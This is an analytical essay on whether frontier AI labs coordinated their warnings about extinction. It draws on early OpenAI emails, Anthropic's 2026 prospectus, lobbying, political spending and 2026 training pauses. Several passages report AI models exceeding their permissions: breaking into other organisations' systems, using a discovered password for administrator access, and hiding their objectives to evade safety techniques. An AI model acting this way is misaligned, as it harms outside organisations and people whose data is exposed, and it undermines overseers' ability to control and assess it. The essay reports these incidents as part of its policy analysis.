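Much of the private fear was about who would control AI. In September 2017, Musk was negotiating for control of a for-profit company that OpenAI's founders planned to set up. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, wrote to him on behalf of himself and Greg Brockman, another founder. "You are concerned that Demis [Hassabis, of DeepMind] could create an AGI dictatorship", the email said, adding that they were too, according to Tech Emails. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most of the intellectual work that people can. Sutskever argued that, for the same reason, it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become the dictator.

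A permanent dictatorship would be an existential risk even if nobody died, because humanity would lose its prospects for good. But the May 2023 statement mentions only extinction, which is a different danger. The emails suggest that rivalry was a larger part of the founders' worry than the public statements indicated. A critic could go further and say that the companies presented a fear of one another to the public as a fear of machines, but the emails don't quite support that, because the founders also wrote privately about safety.

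The rivalry between OpenAI and DeepMind was bitter. In December 2015, just before OpenAI's public launch, Altman warned Musk that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to OpenAI's new staff to try to kill the project, and asked whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". People who wrote about a competitor this way were unlikely to be planning publicity with that competitor at the time. Hassabis and Altman signed the same sentence about extinction seven years later, after a good deal had changed.

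### What the founders thought would attract recruits and money

The emails show the founders discussing publicity, but not how useful the fear of AI was to them, which would have been more damaging. In November 2015 Musk said that OpenAI should announce a much larger sum than $100 million to avoid sounding hopeless compared with Google and Facebook. He suggested a commitment of $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not provide. By OpenAI's own count, the non-profit eventually raised less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. The founders were therefore willing to publicize a figure far larger than the donations that followed.

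A few weeks later Musk sent Altman a new opening paragraph for OpenAI's launch announcement. He thought the press would mostly quote that paragraph, and he wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". If fear was OpenAI's best recruiting tool, we would expect to find it there. But in his draft Musk promised to spread AI's benefits widely, with no duty to make a profit, and admitted that the pay was low. He did not mention extinction. The announcement OpenAI published described the benefits of human-level AI and then said, in the same sentence, that it could damage society "if built or used incorrectly".

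Sutskever was franker about openness, another of the company's principles. In January 2016 he told Musk that OpenAI would need to become less open as it got closer to building AI. Sharing all its research was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term, he wrote, "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup". The founders were prepared to write privately that a public ideal was useful to them, so the lack of a similar email about extinction is some evidence that they didn't think of the danger in this way. This evidence is weak because the public has read only the emails that one side or the other wanted it to see.

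A June 2015 email comes closer to the evidence critics are looking for. Altman and Musk had been preparing a letter calling for AI regulation. Altman proposed waiting until their new lab was running, then releasing the letter with a remark that starting the lab had made him think about what constraints the world needed for safety. He offered to leave Musk's name off and expected more people to support the letter once it was public. Musk agreed to all of this.

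The two men privately arranged when a public appeal about AI safety would appear and who would seem to be behind it. However, they were founding the same lab, so this was a plan within one organisation. If Altman had sent the same message to Hassabis, it would be close to conclusive evidence of coordination between labs. Nothing in the email suggests that Altman thought the danger was invented, and people who sincerely want a letter to succeed also think about its timing. In the end, OpenAI's launch announcement that December did not ask for regulation.

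An email Musk sent in December 2018, after leaving the board, also links danger to money. He gave OpenAI no chance of mattering beside DeepMind without far greater resources, and said it needed "billions per year immediately". He regretted that humanity's future was in Hassabis's hands. Musk was using the fear as a reason to raise money, but he was writing to colleagues who did not need a sales pitch, which is what one would expect if he believed it. The email also shows how the belief could serve the company, since anyone who thinks a rival will endanger the world has a strong reason to want a larger budget.

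A journal is potentially better evidence than an email because its author isn't trying to persuade anybody else. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's journal through discovery. In a 2017 entry, Brockman asked himself what would take him to a billion dollars. OpenAI complained that Musk had "cherry-picked" from the journal, and said Musk had agreed that year that a for-profit structure would be the next step. The best-known extracts, which are about money and control, show that at least one founder hoped to get very rich, as many people had assumed. That hope is compatible with fearing the technology that would make him rich.

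### A coalition of labs

In 2017, Page Hedley, an adviser Dario Amodei had hired, gave OpenAI's executives a presentation about a coalition of AI labs that could avert an arms race, according to *The New Yorker*. No other publicly described internal document concerns coordination between rivals as directly.

Amodei said much the same publicly in his interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast that July. The private and public statements match in subject, date and, more or less, speaker, and few other records allow such a close comparison. In April 2018 OpenAI went further and published a charter promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any careful, well-intentioned project that came close to building AGI first.

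Hedley proposed that labs agree on how to behave, and a safety pact doesn't require anyone to frighten the public. The presentation was also only a suggestion, and the Frontier Model Forum did not appear until six years later. Critics could argue that a company that had considered a coalition in 2017 was well prepared to form one in 2023. But like the oil industry's draft climate plan, the presentation would be much stronger evidence if somebody at another lab had replied to it.

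| Paper | Written for | How it became public | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's email about stopping AI, May 2015 | Musk, a possible donor | Musk's court filings | Shared belief, with some doubt because of the reader |
| Altman's email about a regulation letter, June 2015 | Musk, his future co-founder | Musk's court filings | Planning within one lab, perhaps sincere |
| Musk's email about the launch, December 2015 | Altman | Musk's court filings | Planning within one lab, without using extinction |
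| Sutskever's email about openness, January 2016 | Musk and other founders | OpenAI's blog | Planning within one lab, about a different principle |
| Sutskever's email about dictatorship, September 2017 | Musk and Altman | Musk's court filings | Shared belief, directed at a rival |
| Brockman's journal, 2017 | Himself | Discovery | A wish for money, which fits every account |
| Hedley's presentation, 2017 | OpenAI's executives | *The New Yorker* | An interest in coordination on safety |

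### What Anthropic told people who might buy its shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October, is a share prospectus written for outside investors who could sue the company. The cover lists Amodei and his sister Daniela, along with lawyers from the company and two outside firms. The 93 pages of risk factors include a warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

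*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Anthropic as saying that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, "including our safety research". Anthropic warned that misaligned models, those that pursue aims their makers did not intend, could undermine that work or introduce flaws into later models. It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, such as by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result".

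A company that only wanted to sound powerful and careful would probably have left out the admission that its own safety tests may be getting less reliable, which doesn't make the product look impressive the way a warning that AI might end humanity does. Anthropic also disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that in one case a model used a password it had discovered to gain administrator access and looked at somebody's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own.

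thezvi, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, is unimpressed. He complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats the problem of controlling its models as a mostly ordinary one. The wording gives him some support. One sentence, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), concerns the dangers of advanced AI "if not developed and deployed responsibly". Anthropic does not say there who might develop it irresponsibly. In another passage, it raises the possibility that AI could evolve beyond the ability of "humans to understand and control", according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. So the company does mention loss of control, but as something that AI in general might bring about.

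Amodei's public statements are much more definite than Anthropic's prospectus. He has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. According to Mint, he warned in September that an AI leading a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet by the following September, and perhaps as early as March. In the prospectus a month later, Anthropic said that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". It gave no date or probability, so the wording is compatible with Amodei's estimate but also with a far lower one.

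An investigator would look for this sort of gap, since the same chief executive stood behind both statements within weeks. Either the prospectus understates Amodei's view or his September essay overstated it. We can't tell which from the prospectus, because lawyers would prefer the vaguer sentence in either case. The prospectus also hedges its positive claims. Anthropic's mission to benefit humanity, which it calls its "Company Purpose", comes up 42 times, and the company says it cannot assure investors that it will achieve it.

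Mowshowitz also points out that Anthropic told investors its core plan was to have AI improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals if it failed. Amodei had cited the use of AI to improve AI as a reason to slow down. The two positions are compatible if he wants every lab to slow down together, and the prospectus is consistent with this. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic commits to admitting outside evaluators but leaves the rest of the slowdown to the industry. Still, it is awkward for a company to sell shares based on a plan that its chief executive wants everyone to pursue more slowly.

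In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) argues that Anthropic says little about the risks to everyone else, and that AI needs a second prospectus for the public.

### Fear in the sales material

A prospectus is a sales document as well as a legal one, so critics who believe that fear attracts investors should expect Anthropic to use fear in its prospectus. The Straits Times' *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril* reports that Anthropic spent more than twice as many pages on risks as on describing what it does, and that it argued AI poses threats only AI can confront. Margaret O'Mara, a historian of the technology industry at the University of Washington, said AI differs from earlier technologies because its makers call it both world-changing and dangerous.

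But Anthropic told investors directly that its technology was powerful, so it didn't need a warning to imply it. It said that AI could offer "potentially decisive influence over a broad range of human undertakings", and that its effect on the economy would be greater than that of industrialisation, electricity and the internet. The website Anthropic made for the share sale devotes even less space to danger. There, the company says it is dedicated to securing AI's benefits "and mitigating its risks", then quotes the founders' letter on faster science, economic growth and cures for major diseases. Of the eleven chapters in the video for investors, three are named after customers, one is about computing power, one is about the company's finances, and one covers safety together with research on new models.

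The website is a reasonable test of the theory that fear is a sales pitch, because the people who made it were openly trying to sell something and they led with hope. The founders do mention danger in their letter, writing that anything so powerful "can be used for ill as well as good", according to Mint. A defender of the theory could still say that Anthropic had already frightened investors enough in September and so could be cheerful in November.

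The warnings did not put buyers off. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above its target range of $70 to $78, and they ended their first day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). This doesn't show that the warnings helped, since revenue had also grown, to $16.3 billion in the first half of the year from $1.2 billion a year earlier. Investors seem to have cared more about the company's finances than about the warnings. Saini and Wang's *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* reports that some investors cut their estimate of the company's value from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion in a week, after it disclosed some financial details at an investor event.

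### Why companies list so many dangers

American law gives a company strong reasons to list every danger it can think of. Under the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares can recover their losses if the registration statement misstated something important or omitted a required fact. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the officers who signed the statement and the banks that sold the shares can avoid liability only by proving that they took reasonable care.

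Warnings also help protect companies that make optimistic statements. Courts generally don't treat a hopeful forecast as misleading if the company published specific warnings with it. A company that says AI will transform the economy is therefore legally safer if it also explains in detail what could go wrong.

Investors who lose money can complain that a company hid a risk, but can hardly complain that it sounded too gloomy. The threat of a lawsuit therefore encourages companies to disclose risks, and nothing comparable restrains them from exaggerating. Anthropic's lawyers had a further reason to mention extinction because the chief executive had already talked about it so much. Leaving it out would have invited the question of why he told the public one thing and shareholders another. That reason applied whether or not he meant what he said.

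The State of AI saw more significance in the filing. It argued in September that Anthropic had faced unusually few consequences in five years of discussing existential risk, and that this would change once officers and directors had to sign a document about it. That is true of reassurances, because Anthropic would have taken a legal risk by telling the SEC that extinction was impossible. But signing a warning carried almost no legal risk, so the signatures add little to the evidence that the warning is sincere.

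The length of the list is even weaker evidence. Mills counts 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 50,400 in Quantinuum's and 15,600 in the one from Meta, which went public as Facebook in 2012. Quantinuum makes quantum computers and nobody accuses it of stoking fears of extinction, yet its list is almost three quarters as long as Anthropic's. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies going public commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks. Most of Anthropic's 93 pages would be there even if nobody had ever worried about extinction, because the company has to warn investors about hackers, lawsuits, hundreds of billions of dollars in computing contracts and its fight with the Pentagon.

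SpaceX, which owns a rival AI lab, sold shares in June with a shorter list of risks. The list took up at most 15% of its filing, compared with about 28% of Anthropic's. Mills calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to give such extreme existential warnings in a prospectus. If Mills is right, Musk, who has warned of "civilisation destruction", emphasised that danger much less when he was selling shares. But SpaceX mostly sells rocket launches and satellite internet, so his lawyers had less reason to dwell on AI. The comparison is evidence against the idea that every AI company warns of extinction when it needs investors, though it doesn't show what Musk believes.

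*The Information Content of Mandatory Risk Factor Disclosures in Corporate Filings* (Campbell, Chen and colleagues, 2014) found that companies facing greater risks wrote more about risk in their filings, and gave more space to the kinds of risk they faced. A long risk-factor section on AI safety is therefore slight evidence that Anthropic and its lawyers think the risk is real.

Companies that sell no AI now list it as a risk too. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies listed in the United States. The share that mentioned AI risks rose from 4% in 2020 to more than 43% in 2024. Most wrote about legal and competitive risks, and many used generic language. Thousands of firms can't have agreed on this, and most of them had no AI product to promote. They faced the same new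 technology and had the same legal duty to disclose risks, and their lawyers could read one another's filings. These factors are enough to explain similar warnings in AI companies' prospectuses.

Google's parent, Alphabet, told investors in its annual report for 2018 that AI products could raise "ethical, technological, legal, and other challenges". Such language can commit a company to very little, because it is broad enough to cover anything from a biased search result to the end of civilisation.

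### What nobody has found

None of the emails, exhibits or filings described here shows rival labs planning a message about extinction together. This is weak evidence against the allegation, because such a plan probably wouldn't have turned up in them. The best-known emails are from OpenAI's first few years, whereas the critics' strongest case concerns May 2023. Musk's lawyers were looking for evidence of broken promises about a charity. No comparable collection of internal papers from Google DeepMind or Anthropic has become public.

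If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the labs agreed on their warnings in 2023, and that papers like these would have had a 5% chance of revealing such an agreement, finding nothing should lower their estimate only to about 9.5%. The papers are more informative about sincerity, because they do cover the years when several founders first said they were afraid.

Any messages that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei exchanged in May 2023 would be far more useful. So would the Center for AI Safety's emails asking them to sign its statement, since they might show whether anyone told one chief executive what the others had promised. These messages and emails could come out only through a leak, a voluntary release or a lawsuit such as the ones now pending.

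Share offerings may soon provide another test. Anthropic submitted a confidential first draft of its prospectus on 1 June 2026. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains that a company must publish its earlier drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the shares to investors. Anyone can therefore compare what Anthropic wrote about extinction in June with what it wrote in October, after the break-in at Hugging Face and the public resignation of one of its researchers. If the warning grew stronger, events or publicity probably contributed.

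OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, and Saini and Wang expect it to list by early 2027. Altman said in September that it would not go public in 2026, citing safety concerns, and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". If the listing goes ahead, OpenAI will have to publish its drafts too. Similar wording in its final prospectus would be very weak evidence of coordination, since its lawyers have had Anthropic's to copy from. Similar wording in the June drafts would be stronger evidence, because neither company could read the other's drafts when it wrote its own. The two also use different law firms, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). If the same unusual sentence about extinction appears in both June drafts, it will need an explanation, and any banks that worked on both offerings would be the first to ask.

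## Whether lobbying, releases and pauses match the warnings

A company's conduct is some evidence of whether it believes its own warnings. If a lab says AI could end humanity but opposes every rule that might prevent this, the warning probably serves some other purpose, whereas a lab that gives up money because of the danger probably believes in it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, because it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean what they said. But neither hypocrisy nor sacrifice is evidence of an agreement between labs unless one lab's conduct depends on another's promise.

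The most common complaint, that the labs warn about AI and keep building it, is a poor test of their sincerity. A fisherman who thinks the bay is running out of fish may sincerely want a quota and still go out every morning, because his rivals would catch whatever he left. But if the council proposed a quota and he campaigned against it, his neighbours would start to doubt him. The labs claim to be in the same position, so their response to a proposed rule for everyone is better evidence about their sincerity than their decision to release another model.

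### The European Union's AI Act

In September 2022, while the European Union was still drafting the AI Act, OpenAI sent European officials a seven-page paper about it. *Time* obtained the paper through freedom of information requests, and Perrigo (2023) made it public in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*.

The draft law put strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including human oversight. OpenAI argued that its general-purpose models were not high-risk. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system", it wrote, although customers might use it in high-risk ways. It also asked lawmakers to drop an amendment about systems whose output could pass for a person's. It wanted exemptions for some uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions for a teacher to check.

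The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of general models fewer duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. Altman had spent the previous month touring world capitals and calling for global regulation of AI.

The contradiction is less sharp than it looks. OpenAI wrote the paper two months before it released ChatGPT and eight months before Altman signed the extinction statement. The Act's high-risk category mostly covered sensitive uses such as hiring, and someone can think GPT-3 fairly harmless while fearing a much more capable successor. OpenAI told Perrigo that policymakers had asked for its comments and that the Act had since changed a good deal. The paper is better evidence for the complaint that AI companies resist rules on their current products while talking freely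 about future ones.

Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on the companies that build general models. According to Perrigo, they argued that the strictest duties should fall on businesses that apply the models to risky tasks. Like the telephone companies in *Twombly*, each of the three had its own reason to resist, so their similar lobbying could have arisen without an agreement. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice for complying with the Act, but Meta refused.

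### California's two safety bills

SB 1047, a California bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans against disasters such as biological attacks. On 21 August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic each wrote a letter about the bill, and The Decoder reported that they took opposite sides.

OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter, arguing that the federal government should handle national security risks and that a "patchwork of state laws" would slow innovation. It supported three bills in Congress, which it described as backing a government institute for AI safety, widening access to research resources, and teaching people about AI. None of these would obviously have required a lab to do anything. OpenAI also compared AI to the telephone and the internet, though fifteen months earlier Altman had signed a sentence that compared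 its risks to pandemics and nuclear war.

Two former employees, quoted in DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill*, complained that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once it was "on the table". This criticism is stronger than the one about the European paper because the bill, SB 1047, dealt with catastrophes. OpenAI reasonably argued that federal agencies know more about weapons. But Congress had passed no comparable law, and someone who feared extinction would usually prefer an imperfect rule for all the big labs to no rule. OpenAI could still have been sincere if it thought the bill would do little for safety.

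Anthropic's support was lukewarm. Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but that the company was "not certain of this". Anthropic and others had asked for changes, and by then Wiener had amended the bill to meet many of the industry's concerns. According to Fortune (2024), he had replaced a criminal penalty for lying to the government with a civil one and dropped plans for a new state regulator. Google and Meta also objected to the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

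Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, a transparency bill. That August, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a company as complying with state rules if it had signed either the European code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had signed both, so it would probably have had nothing new to do under its proposal.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, saying it would prefer a federal law but that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". The endorsement came late, after both houses had recently voted overwhelmingly for the bill and with the final vote due that Friday, according to NBC News' *Anthropic backs California bill that would mandate AI transparency measures*. Anthropic therefore risked little in California. The endorsement drew more hostility in Washington, where Sacks soon accused the company of using fear to capture regulators.

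### Money on opposite sides

In 2025 Congress also considered federal pre-emption, which would have barred states from making their own AI rules. Quartz's *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation* reports that Amodei called the proposal "too blunt" and that Congress dropped it from the larger bill that contained it. In the 2026 elections, two networks of political groups spent heavily on opposite sides of this argument. Both networks include super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money directly to candidates.

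Leading the Future opposes rules that would "unduly constrain or delay AI development", and in 2025 it and an affiliate ran a $10 million campaign for pre-emption. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm gave Leading the Future $50 million, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave it $25 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, by Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, puts the Brockmans' total political spending at $50 million, mostly for Republican campaigns.

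The other network, Public First, wants stricter rules. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's non-profit arm, and opposed pre-emption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards" (Anthropic, 2026). It gave another $20 million in July. Amodei also gave $1 million to a related super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026).

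Both companies keep some distance from the campaigning. OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (June 2026) that it had never donated to a super PAC and that the Brockmans had acted in a personal capacity. But a month earlier Nathan Leamer, who runs an affiliate of Leading the Future, had described OpenAI as one of four entities funding his project, according to Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. OpenAI and Leading the Future deny this, though OpenAI accepts that Lehane, its head of global affairs, gave advice when the network was starting.

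Anthropic (2026) said in July that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence the election of a candidate. This restriction matters less than it sounds, because money for public education can free other donors' money for campaigns. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic also set up an ordinary, employee-funded political committee in April that can give directly to candidates from both parties.

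The networks' most expensive clash was over Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier model safety. When he ran for Congress, Public First spent $15 million supporting him and Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Over the whole election, Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

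Much of the $117 million came from investors and other donors, so it would be an exaggeration to say that two labs spent it fighting each other. The fight is still strong evidence against a joint plan to win favourable regulation, because the members of such a plan would at least have to agree on which regulation they wanted. If the industry were funding both sides to secure access to Congress, we would expect the same donors to give to both, as companies that want access often do, and not to spend against each other in a Manhattan primary. The fight is weaker evidence against a joint advertising plan, because two companies could agree to make their products sound frightening and still disagree about the law.

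Brockman's donation does not fit Altman's speeches, but this may reflect a disagreement inside OpenAI. Employees pressed Lehane about the Leading the Future network at a tense meeting in May. Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* quotes an internal message in which Brockman wrote that the network had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He and his wife abandoned a second donation of $25 million. Public First's donors included employees of OpenAI and Google, according to its co-founder Brad Carson.

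OpenAI also changed its position on state laws. It had supported an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, but after its employees objected, it switched to a much stronger bill, SB 315, which passed. It also suggested that SB 315, SB 53 and the RAISE Act could set the standard for federal law. Asking for protection from lawsuits doesn't prove that OpenAI thought its warnings were false, because a company that expected a catastrophe would want that protection most, but it did mean asking victims to bear more of the cost.

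| Company | European AI Act | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 and later state laws | Political money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lobbied in 2022 to keep general models out of the high-risk category; signed the code of practice | Opposed | Asked for a way around SB 53; in 2026 endorsed SB 315 and praised SB 53 and RAISE | Says it has given nothing; its president and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future |
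| Anthropic | Signed the code of practice | Gave qualified support after amendments | Endorsed SB 53; says it has supported laws in several states | $40 million to Public First Action; $1 million from Amodei to a related super PAC |
| Google | Lobbied for lighter duties on large providers; signed the code of practice | Objected | Did not publicly support SB 53 | Some employees gave to Public First |
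| Meta | Refused to sign the code of practice | Objected | Did not publicly support SB 53 | $65 million in two dormant committees, and others for state races |

The figures for Meta come from *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, which had recorded only $1.9 million of actual spending by the company's committees.

A lab's call for regulation in late 2026 was also weaker evidence of sincerity than the same call would have been a few years earlier, because voters had turned against AI. Charlie Blaettler, whose group campaigns against Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation because they realize where public opinion is". By election day, two thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good, so a lab that asked for rules was agreeing with the public.

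### Do the rules burden small rivals?

SB 53 doesn't fit well with the usual allegation of regulatory capture, which is that large labs want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. The law covers only companies whose models need enormous computing power, and NBC News reported that its strictest requirements apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was about nine times that, so the company faces the strictest requirements, while a start-up with a powerful model and few customers would face only the lighter ones.

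Amodei told KQED that SB 53 struck a good balance partly because it treats large and small companies differently, and that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition or "even just be accused" of doing so. A company that expects this accusation has a reason to favour such rules whether or not it secretly wants a monopoly. But the exemption benefits start-ups whatever the company's motive. OpenAI also asked Newsom to exempt smaller developers from duplicate state rules. SB 1047, too, focused on the largest models, and Newsom criticised this focus when he vetoed the bill.

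The record better fits a different kind of capture, in which companies can benefit from a mild law that costs them little, satisfies the public and makes a stricter one less likely. Wiener's office wrote in a California State Senate press release that SB 53 turned voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. A company that already kept those commitments had little to lose, while less careful rivals would have to pay to catch up. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic praised the law for preserving flexibility in how developers carry out their safety measures.

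OpenAI's record fits this account better than Anthropic's. It worked to lighten the European law, opposed SB 1047 and asked California to accept agreements it had already signed. The best evidence that large AI companies tried to push a burden onto smaller firms concerns Google and Microsoft. In Europe they wanted the heaviest duties to fall on companies that apply general models. These companies are often smaller than the ones that build the models. But Google and Microsoft pursued this by asking for lighter rules on their own models, not by raising fears.

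In July 2026 Anthropic said that governments should have a way to "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. Such a rule could delay Anthropic's own products, but it could also protect a company whose models were already on the market when the government blocked a competitor's.

Of the policies Anthropic supports, the ones that would help it most directly are tighter export controls on advanced chips and measures against distillation (training a model on the output of a better one). Both would hold back its Chinese competitors. Anthropic says this would keep democracies ahead of authoritarian states, and it may believe that, but critics looking for a rule that suits its business would find a better example in these policies than in SB 53.

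### What the pauses cost

In August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. The pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It stopped more work in September after further incidents. Then the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its permissions in tests.

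In the same month as the first pauses, Anthropic suspended its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. It also stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own. It had good reason to stop the tests, because some of its models had broken into other organisations' systems during such tests. But stopping them did not itself pause AI development, and it temporarily reduced what outsiders could find out about the new models.

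Both companies kept releasing products. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra in September and that Anthropic had launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. It also complained that no company supporting Amodei's call to slow down had named a model it would delay. This was true in mid-September, but OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks, and in November Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks.

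Shelving a nearly finished model is probably the most expensive of these acts. OpenAI had already paid to develop GPT-6.1 Astra, and it lost the sales. Anthropic, which had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, benefited. A month after that release, thezvi thought Anthropic "clearly" had the best product on offer. If the two companies had secretly agreed to hold back their models, OpenAI would have had a strong complaint.

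The pauses suggest that OpenAI took the present dangers of its models seriously, but they are weaker evidence that its leaders fear extinction. Customers don't want software that exceeds its permissions, and a company that has just broken into somebody else's systems has good reason to avoid doing it again. An executive who thought talk of extinction was nonsense might have made the same decision on legal advice.

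Anthropic's delay is harder to explain as a response to a faulty product, because the model did not exist yet. The cost of the delay is also harder to estimate. According to thezvi, Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks. If the lack of a new model reduced sales by 5% for six weeks (an invented figure), Anthropic would lose about $400 million in revenue. It has also promised to pay for vast amounts of computing power "regardless of actual usage", so idle machines would be expensive, although it could use some of them to serve customers. The company announced the delay after its listing, so its new shareholders will bear part of the cost.

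In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and withdrew a much more demanding promise, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

This counts against Anthropic, because a promise to make a large sacrifice is poor evidence of belief if the company drops it as the sacrifice gets closer. The change also makes sense for a sincere company that thinks less careful rivals would take the lead if it stopped. But that argument is convenient for Anthropic, since in a close race it would almost never require the company to stop. The new condition isn't coordination either, because it makes Anthropic's restraint depend on its rivals' progress and not on anything they have promised.

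### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic suffered its largest political loss the same month, when the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk, a designation the government normally uses for suppliers that a foreign adversary might control. The stated cause was that the Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for any lawful purpose, while Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

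The dispute between the two sides had been building for some time. According to Quartz, Anthropic had turned down requests from federal law enforcement in 2025 to use its models for certain purposes, including domestic surveillance, which its rules forbid.

The extinction warnings do not seem to have been the main cause of the dispute. Altman and Hassabis had signed the same 2023 statement as Amodei, and the Pentagon did not treat their companies, OpenAI and Google, as a risk. But the warnings may have made the dispute worse. Anthropic had already annoyed the White House by supporting state laws and talking about danger, and Amodei was absent from a dinner Trump gave for technology executives. An administration that liked the company better might have settled the matter quietly.

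Anthropic's refusal is good evidence that it will give up business for some of its principles, but only slight evidence that it believes its extinction warnings, because a company can object to surveillance without expecting AI to cause extinction. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within days.

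## The September 2026 calls to slow down and the antitrust suit

The labs spent much of 2026 fighting over regulation, customers and military contracts. But when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, the heads of three rival labs, Altman, Musk and Hassabis, publicly replied in support by that evening. Six days later, four subscribers sued the labs, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI down.

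This episode is the hardest to explain for anyone who doubts that the labs coordinate. In September 2026 the rival labs answered one another directly, and one promised to do what another had just done, whereas in May 2023 a non-profit wrote the statement and collected the signatures.

### The months before the essay

In June, Anthropic had made something like an offer to its rivals. Its in-house institute published an essay on recursive self-improvement, the prospect of an AI system designing and building its own successor. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes the company as writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Expecting to pause is weaker than promising to, but Anthropic made the pause conditional on its rivals doing the same, as a party to an agreement would. It also said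 it would spend the coming months organising conversations with policymakers, researchers and other AI companies about coordination.

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The breach also affected a second company, Modal Labs. Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In July, more than six weeks before Amodei's essay, he said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare.

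More than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which came out on 28 July. They wrote that every company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, as thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*.

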